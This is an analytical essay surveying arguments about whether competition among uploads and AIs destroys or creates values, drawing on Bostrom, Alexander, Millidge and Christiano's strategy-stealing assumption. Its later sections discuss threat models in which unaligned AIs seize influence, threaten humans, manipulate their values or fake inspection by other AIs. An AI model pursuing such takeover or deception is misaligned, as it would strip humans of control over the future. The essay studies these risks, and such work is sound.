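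The argument is about averages, though. An upload that owned property and never copied itself could stay rich among billions of poor ones, as long as nobody robbed it. Bostrom separates two meanings of "outcompeted". Minds that still enjoy life might lose all their resources and die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because the rivals of these minds would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. He makes an exception for rivals that increase total wealth, such as unconscious robots that own property, because they could leave the happy minds with a smaller share but more wealth. Bostrom's remedy for the harmful cases is a singleton that could change what selection rewards.

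### Play as a form of advertising

People dance, joke and make up poems, but their Stone Age ancestors already did many such apparently useless things, so disequilibrium doesn't explain this behaviour. A common evolutionary explanation is costly signalling. A weak peacock can't grow and carry an enormous tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of health, and peahens have evolved to prefer it. If art and play work in the same way, they might survive fierce competition because they help those who engage in them to compete, and consciousness might last for a similar reason.

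Bostrom is sceptical. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without them. Advanced minds would also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Banks already rely on account statements more than on a borrower's expensive watch, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly. This second objection is the stronger one, because competition would favour the more efficient signal.

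Costly displays can also be worthless or harmful. At the potlatches of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs competed by publicly destroying large amounts of wealth. Bostrom writes that even if future minds do advertise themselves, their signals might resemble the croak of a toad rather than the song of a nightingale.

### Whether the most productive worker is a happy one

A decade later, Bostrom (2014) returned to the workers in the second scenario in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*. He warned readers not to imagine how they would feel in the workers' place, because engineers could set an upload's mood directly, whatever its circumstances, with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. In the economy he describes, the owners of capital choose the mood and want the highest return, so the workers' happiness depends on which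 mood gets the most work done.

People today are moderately happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4 in worldwide surveys, which might suggest that moderate happiness helps minds like ours to function. It may not help an edited mind in a computer, even if it helped hunter-gatherers on the savannah. Bostrom also suggests that cheerfulness may have spread because it made people popular, by showing that they were healthy and well regarded. In that case human brains are happier than their work requires, and an owner of edited minds could profit by removing the excess happiness.

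The best mood for most jobs might be joyful eagerness. The workers could be free from illness and live in mountain palaces, since virtual scenery costs little, and their lives might be close to paradise. Or the best mood might be an anxious determination to avoid mistakes, since happy minds may wander more. Bostrom pictures a worker in pain, running on a steep treadmill with no break until death in 49 years. He claims only that we don't know which of these to expect.

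Much depends on how much productivity differs between cheerful and anxious workers. If both produced the same amount, an owner with the slightest kindness would choose cheerful ones. If anxious workers made their owner's wealth grow even 1% faster per period, owners who chose cheerful workers out of kindness would fall further behind each period. The answer could also vary by occupation, with curiosity improving research and worry improving safety checks.

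In the longer run, pleasure and pain might disappear. An artificial agent could choose its actions using a utility function, which gives each outcome an explicit numerical score, without feeling anything about the result.

### What might survive optimisation for power

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether such pictures underrate a fully competitive world. Power-maximisers would have to build spaceships, outwit clever rivals and keep learning, so they would not be mindless slime. How good their world would be depends on how closely the things we value are connected to the abilities needed to win.

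Traits that usually occur together tend to stop doing so when optimisation targets only one of them. Among wild horses, speed may go with good health, but breeders who select only for speed can end up with fast horses whose legs break easily. A valuable trait is therefore safe only if competence requires it, or if it is the most efficient way to get something that competence requires.

Consciousness may have the best chance of surviving competition. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether any agent that models the world and itself, and can examine its own thinking, is conscious. If so, removing consciousness would also remove abilities that help agents win. Someone in his audience objected that a superintelligence might release a mindless blight in each new galaxy. Carlsmith replied that the blight might meet intelligent opponents or unfamiliar problems, though he accepted that unintelligent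 power-maximisers were possible. Bostrom's outsourcing scenario suggests another way consciousness could be lost, in which the economy as a whole is brilliant but no part of it models itself. Even if consciousness survived, it would not be enough to make a world good, since the worker on the treadmill is conscious too.

The case that pleasure would survive competition is weaker. Agents in a competitive world would still have preferences, and pleasure may be tied to getting what one wants. But a chess program plays to win without any obvious enjoyment, and an agent with a utility function might do the same on a larger scale. If feelings survived because they motivate agents, pain would probably survive too.

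Function evidently produces beauty sometimes, but competition would not favour beautiful designs over equally effective ugly ones. Some people hope that beauty is just elegant function. A gazelle, for example, is beautiful, and evolution shaped it to run. Carlsmith's counterexample is the missile, whose form also suits its function but which he finds much less beautiful. He finds factories slightly more beautiful than missiles.

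Love might survive to the extent that cooperation helps those who cooperate. But cooperating for advantage gives no reason to be kind to those too weak to return the favour, and care for the weak is a large part of what people value in love. Parental love has a further problem because it evolved among animals whose young need years of care, and an upload's copy needs none.

Variety is a more plausible source of value in a competitive world. People recoil from a universe full of identical paperclips partly because it is monotonous. A competitive world might be more like a rainforest, with new strategies constantly appearing, especially if no single strategy beats all the others. With Bostrom's modules, however, the advantages of a common standard push everyone towards the same design. Variety also adds little value if it is only variety among unconscious machines.

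Such a world might also contain good things nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith doubts that this should count for much, because any specific thing is unlikely to appear unless something connects it to power. He suggests that we might feel about a world of power-maximisers as we feel about wild nature, which has both splendour and a great deal of suffering. He still thinks nobody should simply allow unlimited competition, because it could plausibly be terrible.

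### Teilhard de Chardin and the Omega Point

Some thinkers deny that goodness and power can be separated in the long run. In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin argued that evolution is a rise of consciousness towards union with God. He held that all matter has an inner side, a faint beginning of mind, as well as the outer side that physics describes, and that the inner side becomes more intense as matter forms more complex structures, from molecules to cells to brains.

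Humans continue the process together. Because the Earth is a sphere, a growing humanity can't spread out forever, so its ideas meet and form what Teilhard calls the noosphere, a layer of thought around the planet. He expected this layer to converge on an "Omega Point", where all minds unite. Each mind would stay distinct, because in his view true union makes each member more fully itself, as happens between lovers or in a good team. He thought that only love can unite people in this way, and that some form of it exists in all matter.

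In Teilhard's theory, power and goodness therefore grow together through union. He thought that individuals or races who try to rise by separating themselves from others drag the world backwards, so his theory gives little support to the hope that ruthless competition will produce goodness.

Teilhard granted that a comet, a plague or a war could in theory destroy humanity, but he was sure that none would do so too early. He argued that life and thought had each arisen only once on Earth, and that the universe would be absurd if its one thinking branch failed. Bostrom's selection effect undermines this reasoning, because anyone able to ask whether thought will survive will find that it has survived so far, even if it usually dies out.

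The biologist Peter Medawar, in a 1961 review of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, objected that no scientific evidence supports the idea that evolution has a main track. Medawar allowed that evolution often increases order, and that a fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium. But this order is information, and Teilhard gave no good reason to equate information with consciousness. In Bostrom's first scenario, information grows while consciousness vanishes. Even the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote an admiring introduction to Teilhard's book, suggested that complexity might be a precondition of mind rather than its cause.

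In a 1960 review, excerpted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), the philosopher Michael Polanyi complained that Teilhard de Chardin's book was so ambiguous that readers with opposite opinions could enjoy it equally. In the epilogue, *The Christian Phenomenon*, Teilhard admits that he would probably never have proposed the Omega Point, the book's central idea, if his faith had not already given him the model for it.

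### Nick Land and intelligence as its own end

The philosopher Nick Land also ties value to power, but without God, love or any promise to humanity. Jessica Taylor's *Book review: Xenosystems* (2024) sets out his position from his blog posts. Land calls it Social Darwinism, by which he means that natural selection has no limits relevant to us. He argues that human intelligence, like every other capacity we prize, came out of an immense slaughter of the less fit, and writes that "everything of value has been built in Hell". In his view, relief from that pressure is merciful but leads to decay.

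Land gives capitalism a similar role. People invented tools and markets for their own purposes, but the growth of both has gradually become an end in itself. Land welcomes this reversal, which many critics of capitalism describe as a disaster, and regards the demand that the economy serve human needs as the stubbornness of an ape.

In his argument about AI, Land rejects the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He argues that thinking changes what the thinker wants. Suppose a pill would make you vastly more intelligent but might change your values unpredictably. To refuse it, you would have to trust something more than intelligence as a guide to what is right, and you would need intelligence to judge whether that trust was wise. Land also argues that those who refuse to think further will lose to those who continue.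 He concludes that pursuing anything we consistently want requires intelligence that seeks its own increase, which he calls Pythia.

Taylor, who has worked on AI alignment, accepts part of this and would take the pill. Most people's values are too vague to settle what they would do with a galaxy, so they would have to think before they could want anything definite. But Taylor doesn't think the argument rules out a highly intelligent machine with a fixed goal, such as making paperclips. The machine would value intelligence and growth because they lead to more paperclips. Taylor expects it to have much the same priorities as a machine with humane goals for perhaps millions of years, until it was time to use the resources it had gathered. Competition may therefore ensure that every winner seeks intelligence, even if none values it for its own sake.

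Taylor also finds a tension in Land's claim that selection has no limits. Land describes governments that learn by imitating outside competition within their own institutions. If one learned well enough, nobody would gain by leaving it, and evolutionary competition might end.

The claim that relief from selection brings decay is plausible for genes, because harmful mutations accumulate when selection stops removing them. It is much less plausible for digital minds, which could use the error correction that Shulman suggested for space probes, without any copy having to die in a struggle. A mind that learns may still change for the worse, but preventing that requires judging the changes, and competition tests only whether they help the mind win.

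That standard is the main problem with Land's position. Bostrom observes that a plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its victory would still not be good. *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (Triple Ampersand, 2025) attacks Land's position as immune to reasons. Someone who counts only winning as evidence of value can dismiss any objection as a loser's complaint, but can't explain why the losers are wrong.

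## Whether competition destroys cooperative values or creates them, from 2014

Bostrom's scenarios were about minds that could copy and edit themselves. In 2014 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, that the same process already operates in ordinary life, from fish farming to the housing market. The essay became a starting point for later writers who fear that competition destroys whatever people value. In 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge replied that human kindness came from competition.

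### The pattern in Alexander's examples

Moloch is an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for bad outcomes that nobody chose and no one person can stop. His purest example is an imaginary country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anyone who breaks a rule or speaks out against one. All the citizens may hate the rules, but each obeys for fear of the others.

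Most of his examples are more realistic. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that removes one farm's waste costs that farm $300 a month. While all the filters are running, a farmer who switches his off saves $300 and loses $1. If all thousand farmers do this, each saves $300 and loses $1,000.

In another example, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. They multiply until food runs short. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of its members starve. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that revived it would die out.

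Alexander finds the same pattern in sweatshops, arms races and the bidding for houses near good schools. Competitors all want more of something, such as profit or food, and get a chance to gain it by sacrificing something else. Those who take the chance do better, and the rest have to follow or disappear. Once everyone has followed, nobody is ahead anymore, but what they sacrificed is gone. Alexander thought this would continue until competitors had nothing left to sacrifice.

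### What has held the process back

Life is clearly better than that, and Alexander gave four reasons. Sometimes there are more resources than anyone can use, as when a dead whale sinks to the sea floor and the animals that find it feast for a while. Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave-owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, and a religious sect can't have babies faster than women can bear them. Many competitions also reward people for satisfying others. A coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers, and a politician has to please voters. Finally, people coordinate through laws, guilds, customs and friendships, and punish those who break the rules.

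Alexander expected technology to weaken all four restraints on competition. Minds that can copy themselves would use up any spare resources. Drugs and tracking devices could get around the limits of a slave's body. A plantation with coffee-picking robots would no longer need to attract workers, and if its pesticide made customers sick without their knowledge, it could ignore customers' interests too. Technology might improve coordination, but coordination fails against anyone stronger than all the coordinators together, and a country that coordinates well at home still has foreign rivals. Alexander concluded that only a superintelligent AI that shared human values and could suppress all its competitors would end the process.

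Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* makes a similar argument using a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. After 74 generations, the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. The virus no longer had to make a protein coat, so strands that kept only what they needed for copying outcompeted the rest. Sotala fears that love of music, jokes and company will disappear too once technology removes the conditions that made them useful. The experiment is good evidence that selection removes what the environment no longer requires, but it doesn't show which human traits a future economy will stop requiring.

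Alexander's argument about technology is also somewhat one-sided. A harmful pesticide lets growers profit by acting against their customers' interests, but a cheap test for it makes profit depend on those interests again. His strongest case is the robot, because once robots replace a plantation's workers, no comparable invention would make the plantation need them again.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, objected that the world doesn't work as the essay describes. Science has severe problems, for instance, but scientists have cooperated to expose poor statistics and raise standards. Governments hand out favours to companies, but few seize most of their country's wealth. These examples show that the restraints are stronger than Alexander's gloomier passages suggest. They are weaker evidence against his forecast, which is about what happens when the restraints fail.

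Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* proposed that niceness can win if people are 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. In the fish farm example, suppose each farmer cares about a neighbour's dollar 5% as much as their own. Switching off a filter then costs the farmer $1 plus 5% of the $999 that the neighbours lose, or about $51, which is much less than the $300 it saves. To keep their filters on, the farmers would have to care about their neighbours about 30% as much as they do about themselves. A little kindness may still be enough if it makes people willing to vote for a law requiring filters, since a law binds everyone.

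### Two problems under one name

Carlsmith thinks that Alexander's essay doesn't adequately separate negative-sum dynamics from value asymmetries. In summarizing the pattern, Alexander writes that those who refuse to sacrifice a value die out, and also that everyone's relative position ends up about the same as before. These claims conflict, because the relative position of those who die out has changed a great deal.

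The claim about relative positions fits the fish farmers. The same farmers remain at the end, all poorer, and all would gain from an agreement to fine anyone who switched off a filter. The claim about dying out fits the rats, though their case is ambiguous. If the surviving rats love art and gave it up reluctantly, they might welcome a rule that set aside an hour a day for it. But if they descend from rats that never cared about art, the rule would take away an hour of foraging and give them nothing they want.

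Some of Alexander's cases fit neither description. If coffee growers clear the habitat of a rare bird, the growers may all be content, while the bird and the people who wanted to protect it lose. The growers would then have no reason to agree among themselves to stop.

An ordinary law could stop fish farms from polluting a lake, so an all-powerful AI would be an extreme remedy. Alexander's argument for one is stronger where some competitors like the outcome and would never agree to change it. But most of his present-day examples, such as arms races and bidding for houses, are like the fish farms. The value asymmetries appear mainly in his picture of the far future, where the evidence is weakest.

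### Slack and competition between groups

Alexander later took a more favourable view of competition in Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* (2020), which describes a planet of eyeless animals. An eye there has three parts, which are useless until an animal has all of them, and each part requires the animal to eat 1% more food. Under perfect competition, an animal with one part always loses to neighbours with none, so eyes never evolve. If competition is looser, some of these animals' lineages survive long enough to evolve the complete eye. With no competition, complete eyes occasionally appear but don't spread.

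Slack, the room to do something that has no immediate benefit, can therefore produce stronger competitors in the end. But no animal can create it alone, because one that competes less hard loses. A group can create slack for its members if it has rules and a way to enforce them. Universities, for example, give tenure to good researchers, who can then spend ten years on a difficult problem. If tenure produces better research, competition between universities should spread the practice.

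The human body is the most successful example. The descendants of a cell that divides as fast as it can will outnumber its neighbours, as happens in cancer. But bodies full of such cells die, so evolution has produced bodies that suppress them, partly with immune cells that kill them. Competition between bodies thus enforces cooperation among cells.

Without such rules, selection between groups can go badly wrong. Slate Star Codex describes an experiment in which scientists divided insects into colonies and killed off any colony that grew too large, hoping to breed insects that had fewer young. The insects instead evolved to eat one another's young, which kept the colonies small, but not through restraint.

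Slack also doesn't give people good motives. A reader replied that a tenured researcher who cares only about keeping the job will spend the free time playing video games, and that only someone who already wants to make discoveries will use it to make them.

### Millidge's case that competition made us kind

Alexander's 2014 essay treats love, art and philosophy as flourishing while competition is weak. Millidge (2026) disputes this in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the text of a December 2025 keynote. Millidge argues that humans evolved under Malthusian competition like every other species, so a theory which implies that such competition destroys all values must be wrong somewhere.

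Millidge argues that groups overpower people who fight alone, so the feelings that hold groups together spread. Affection leads people to help each other in trouble. Anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty and justice. Millidge regards liberalism as a later invention of the same kind, because it allows people with different beliefs to work together. On this view, slack mostly lets values drift at random, and most random changes are for the worse.

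Cooperation can spread in this way even though free riders do better than cooperators within every group. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, one with 90 cooperators and the other with 10. Each person leaves one successor plus a bonus equal to the share of cooperators in the group, except that cooperators leave 0.1 fewer. In the first group, cooperators leave 1.8 successors each and free riders 1.9. In the second, they leave 1.0 and 1.1. The cooperators' share falls within both groups, from 90% to 89.5% and from 10% to 9.2%. But their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 59%, because the more cooperative group grew much faster.

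This advantage is temporary if the groups then stay separate, because free riders will gradually take over each of them. It lasts only if groups keep re-forming around cooperators or find ways to punish free riders. Millidge similarly argues that many of our values exist to stop people from cheating.

Human history shows that competition can produce kindness, but it is weak evidence that competition usually does. Competition also produced wasps whose young eat living caterpillars from the inside. And we judge our values by standards that competition gave us, while any intelligent social species might admire its own instincts. A commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, the version of the talk posted to LessWrong, thought evolution could have given tool-using social animals instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

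### Why one strategy may not take everything

Millidge also doubts that competition must end with a single type of winner. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet they are extremely diverse. One reason is that no organism has enough energy to be good at everything, so each one specialises. Another is that each new species creates opportunities for others, such as its parasites.

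A further reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a type depends on how common it is. Suppose a strain of plankton grows 1% faster than its rivals while it is rare. As it spreads, predators and parasites adapt to it, and its lead shrinks by 0.2 percentage points for every ten it gains in share. The lead is gone once the strain makes up half of the population, and above that it would grow more slowly than its rivals, so its share settles at half. A strain with a constant 1% lead would eventually take over almost completely. Millidge compares the effect to politics, where weaker parties band together against anyone who is about to take over.

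Frequency dependence can also favor what is already widespread. The common standard for Bostrom's modules, for example, gains a larger lead as it spreads. Where rarity is an advantage, it helps bad strategies as well as good ones. A swindler does best in a town where everyone else is honest. So we have reason to expect variety among competing AIs, and perhaps some decent ones, but no guarantee that the decent ones will hold much of the power.

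### When cooperation lasts

Selfish agents will cooperate only if cooperating benefits them more than defecting. In a single prisoner's dilemma, it never does. If the same two players meet repeatedly, it may, because each can later punish the other for defecting. In the earlier table, a player scored T = 5 for defecting alone, R = 3 for mutual cooperation and P = 1 for mutual defection.

Let d be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects both the player's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A player who keeps cooperating receives R in every round, which is worth

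R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A player who defects receives T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good if

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives R ≥ T − dT + dP, and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the threshold for d is 2/4, or 0.5. If players are perfectly patient and d is just the chance of meeting again, cooperation can last only if that chance is at least even after every round. When d is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14.

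For cooperation to last, the players can't know which round will be the final one. If they do, both will defect in that round, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start.

Punishing forever is also risky, because one misunderstanding would end cooperation permanently. A milder strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The transcript of Millidge's talk mistakenly describes it as starting with a refusal to cooperate. Two players who started that way would never cooperate, because each would keep copying the other's refusal.

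Milder punishment sustains cooperation only if players are more patient. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect and get 5, then cooperate and get 0, after which the other player cooperates again. Those two rounds are worth 5, while cooperating in both is worth 3 + 3d, so cooperating is at least as good only if d is at least two thirds. Millidge recommends a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which sometimes overlooks a defection. It recovers better from mistakes but requires players to be even more patient.

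Defectors may also escape notice. If a defection triggers permanent punishment only when it comes to light, and the probability of that is q, the same calculation gives

d ≥ (T − R)/((T − R) + q(R − P)).

When everyone notices every defection, the threshold is 0.5, as before. It rises to 0.67 if half of all defections are noticed, and to 0.91 if only a tenth are.

Even a very high d doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, both do best by defecting, however patient they are. The formula gives the conditions under which selfish players can keep cooperating once they have started.

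### Whether AI systems would meet the conditions

Millidge lists six conditions under which competition tends to produce cooperative values, and asks whether a world of many AIs would meet them.

The agents need roughly similar power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. In the formula, an agent strong enough to do well in a conflict has a higher P. If mutual defection gives it 2.5 instead of 1, the threshold for d rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If it gives 3, no amount of patience makes cooperation worthwhile. Millidge notes that an AI could be more powerful than any other single agent and still be weaker than all the others combined, so rival AIs might keep one another in check. Humans and advanced AIs are much less likely to be close enough in power for this to work.

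Cooperation also has to create something to share. People want many different things, so they can usually find something to trade. Millidge worries that an AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers would have less to offer each other. They could still gain by dividing resources peacefully, because war would destroy some resources that both could use. People who own property could also trade with AIs, but people who have only their labour to sell may end up like Alexander's coffee pickers.

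AIs may be better than humans at catching defectors. Humans have to judge a stranger's honesty from words and facial expressions, while one AI might inspect another's code and internal states. This would raise q, as long as the inspected AI can't show one program and run another. Millidge thinks that if inspection worked perfectly, many human values would lose their purpose, because much of morality exists to prevent cheating. He suggests that this might be good. AIs might also be able to bind themselves to keep promises, which raises separate questions about markets.

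AIs could be either strong or weak on memory and reputation. An AI that lasts for centuries and forgets nothing has good reason to protect its reputation, and its d would be close to 1. But an AI that can copy itself, merge with another or return under a new name could escape a bad reputation, much as a dishonest company can close and reopen. Whether AIs meet this condition will depend largely on whether somebody keeps reliable records of their identities.

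Millidge expects AIs to communicate easily by passing internal states directly to each other, whereas humans have to put their thoughts into words. This would leave people out, so Millidge hopes brain-computer interfaces will let them join in.

Limited computing power is the most surprising condition. Millidge regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts that spare people from working out whether each theft would benefit them. An AI that could do this calculation reliably would not need the rule. It might always cooperate and still lack the kind of values moral philosophers discuss, because it would keep checking whether to defect.

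A commenter replied that this doesn't take a superintelligence. Ordinary people drop habits as soon as the habits stop being useful, as children stop asking their parents for lifts when they learn to drive. The commenter distinguished such habits from caring about a friend for the friend's sake, which evolution built into us and which survives when the friend is no longer useful. If AIs learn cooperation only as a useful habit, they will drop it when it stops being useful, whether or not they recalculate its value every time.

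### Kindness to those who can't fight back

Together, the conditions suggest that AIs could cooperate with one another quite well. Several commenters on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* doubted that this would benefit humans. One observed that evolution had made people kind to others of similar power, but that their treatment of other animals was not encouraging. The same worry arises in repeated games, because the weak can't punish anyone who defects against them.

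Another commenter compared AIs to corporations, which keep agreements and guard their reputations. This behavior is useful to people, but a world of only corporations would be dead. AIs might similarly trust one another and form alliances, while excluding humans and feeling nothing.

Kindness may also help competitors without being the strategy that helps them most. One commenter compared Millidge's argument to the computer scientist Juergen Schmidhuber's idea that an AI built to compress its sensory data would be drawn to science and art. Science and art do help with compression, but the AI could do far better by creating streams of data that look random and then revealing the key that makes them trivial to compress. Similarly, friendship is better for a competitor than constant fighting, but an AI that can fill new chips with copies of itself may do better without friends, just as cells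 in a body cooperate almost perfectly without affection.

Millidge thinks AIs might merge into much larger minds, as single cells joined to form animals. He expects such a mind to have fairly broad values, because nobody would join it without getting something they cared about. A commenter pointed out that the terms would depend on bargaining power. If a mind devoted to paperclips has 99% of the power and a newcomer who wants staples has 1%, the merged mind could care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples, and both might be better off. Humans who joined late with little to offer would get a similarly small share.

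One commenter raised the broadest objection, that no natural force reliably produces goodness. The commenter agreed with Millidge that slack doesn't, but said competition doesn't either. Millidge mostly accepted this. He replied that competition can produce goodness, and did in human evolution, but that whether it does depends on the circumstances. He added that widespread cooperation among AIs need not include humans or resemble what we think of as good.

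Because he concedes that competition can't be relied on to make AIs good, he advises people to make as many of them as possible good from the start. The well-meaning majority would then have a strong incentive to unite against any AI that wanted to turn the world into paperclips.

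## Whether good agents can copy their rivals' strategies, from 2019

Millidge's advice assumes that a well-meaning majority can compete successfully with less scrupulous rivals. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already examined that assumption in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, and asks whether humans can expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

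Good agents can copy their rivals' strategies if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, meaning that for every strategy the AI could use, humans with the same resources have an equivalent one. Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough to be a good starting point.

### From noughts and crosses to coalitions

The name comes from combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that guaranteed a win. The first player could put a mark anywhere, then follow that strategy as if playing second. If the strategy required a square the first player already held, they could mark any free square instead, because an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

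The first player "steals" the strategy without seeing anyone use it. The argument only requires that both sides have the same options and that an extra move does no harm. It fails in chess, where a player sometimes loses because every available move makes things worse. It also doesn't show how the first player should play, which may be extremely hard to work out in a large game.

Jessica Taylor proved a related result about contests among many players in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. The players act simultaneously and divide a fixed total of 1. The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on what everyone does, not on the player's identity.

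Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition and the other player is their rival. The coalition learns the rival's strategy, and each member follows it separately. All 100 players are using the same strategy, so by symmetry each can expect 1/100 of the total, and the coalition can expect 99/100. In general, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average by splitting into k − 1 groups the size of the rival, each of which copies the rival.

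The coalition's groups act independently, so it doesn't need to be better organised than the rival. It doesn't need to understand the world better either, because if the rival has bet on the right technology, so has every group that copied it.

The share a coalition is guaranteed rises in steps as the coalition grows. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that a coalition with just under two thirds of the players sometimes can't get more than half of the total. A larger difficulty, which Taylor acknowledged, is that real strategies depend on circumstances. If a rival grows rich from the oil under its land, the coalition won't gain by drilling somewhere else. The coalition would have to copy the rival's general method of turning whatever resources it has into more, and Taylor did not know how to extract such a method from another agent's behaviour.

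### Flexible influence

Taylor's players receive shares, whereas Christiano writes about "flexible influence", which its holders can decide how to use later. Money, land and computers are flexible, but a galaxy full of paperclips is not. Humans need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. They would therefore copy everything a paperclip-seeking AI does except its last step, much as Shulman's Eudaimonians match the Locusts until the race is over.

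Strategies for gathering resources are the easiest to copy. An aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. Some strategies work by helping others with the same values, for instance by hiring only them. A majority can copy this from a minority but not the reverse, because a minority has fewer allies to help. Other strategies may be impossible to copy, such as manoeuvres in a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values. People could keep the option of setting up a different parliament, though Christiano was unsure whether that would be enough.

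He also thinks that, barring extinction, present decisions mostly affect who gets which share of the future and have little effect on the total. Settling space a few decades earlier or later makes little difference over billions of years. Hanson's race is a possible exception, because colonists who burn resources for speed leave less for everyone.

The assumption lowers the standard an AI has to meet. Engineers would need to build an AI that gathers influence as well as an unaligned AI could and leaves people in charge of it, but the AI would not need to know what is good. Many readers doubted that the assumption was a good enough approximation to act on. On the Alignment Forum version of the post, 23 readers recorded a probability that it was. Only four put it above 50%, and the median was 28%.

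In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned the assumption that humans start with 99% of the resources. If nobody solves alignment, unaligned AIs will probably end up with most of them. The 99% case fits a world that has mostly solved alignment, but where someone still builds an unaligned AI by accident or on purpose.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. One is that civilisations like ours may also exist inside computer simulations, which our choices might affect. He sees no particular reason why this would favour either side. The other ten would each give a rival an advantage that a majority might not be able to copy.

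### Goals that are harder to build in

Christiano considers AI alignment the most important of the ten. Suppose engineers can build very intelligent AIs, but every such AI ends up with the goal of making paperclips. Building one is then an excellent strategy for anyone who wants paperclips and useless for everyone else. In a less extreme case, if it is easier to train an AI towards results that people can measure, goals such as profit will have an advantage over goals such as wisdom. Christiano added in the comments that solving alignment might not be enough, because people might still hand their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

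Institutions could create a similar problem. If large organisations work much better when they pursue simple measures of success, a society might end up pursuing those measures too. Christiano worries less about this because institutions are weak without the people who support them. A company with 10,000 employees may be cleverer than any one person, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends. When it behaves badly, it is usually because influential people want the money. Bureaucracies can drift further from what anyone wants, but they are not very good at defending themselves.

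### Attacks on people and their opinions

An AI that wants only paperclips can threaten humans with an engineered plague, but humans can't make the same threat against it. If an aligned AI's goal is to do what certain people want, it needs them to survive long enough to work out what that is. They could hide, or in an extreme case go into cold storage until the danger had passed. The paperclip AI might be vulnerable too, since machines depend on power stations and chip factories, which humans could attack.

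An enemy could change what these people want instead of killing them, and the AI would then faithfully serve the new wishes. People could defend themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but Christiano thinks many would find this harder to bear than physical isolation.

Some values may also be easier to spread than others. A simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might win more converts than a subtle one, so its supporters could gain more influence through persuasion. Christiano often welcomes being persuaded by good arguments, but he would not trust a conversion produced by a computer that had searched through every possible argument for one that worked.

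Values also change from one generation to the next, and Christiano calls this the most obvious way that strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A 16th-century nobleman with detailed wishes for the 21st century could do little to bring them about. Christiano is about ten times less worried about this than about other changes in values. Our own values exist because earlier generations gave way, so he thinks we should be willing to do the same. He also thought in 2019 that machines might well be making most decisions within 60 years, in which case people could choose whether to hand over to a new generation. He was more worried about stranger changes, such as those genetic engineering might bring.

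### Threats, gambles and coalitions

Taylor's proof assumes that the players are dividing a fixed total. Lukas Finnveden noted in a comment that in the real world, a player can also threaten to destroy the thing they are dividing.

In Christiano's example, one group holds 99% of the world and another holds 1%, and the small group threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. If the threat works, the small group gains 49 percentage points, and if it fails, the group loses only the 1% it had. The gamble is therefore worth taking if the chance of success is above 2%. The large group could make the same threat to get the last 1%, but it would be risking 99 points to gain one, so it would need to be more than 99% sure of success.

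Recklessness works similarly. Suppose a risky technology would let a group take an extra 1% of the world from the others, with a 2% chance of killing everyone. The expected share of a group that holds 1% would rise to 1.96%, which is 98% of 2%. For a group that holds 99%, it would fall to 98%. If the majority splits into 99 groups, as in Taylor's proof, each of them would also expect to gain by using the technology. But if all 100 groups copied this strategy and their risks were independent, their gains would cancel out, and the world would have only about a 13% chance of surviving.

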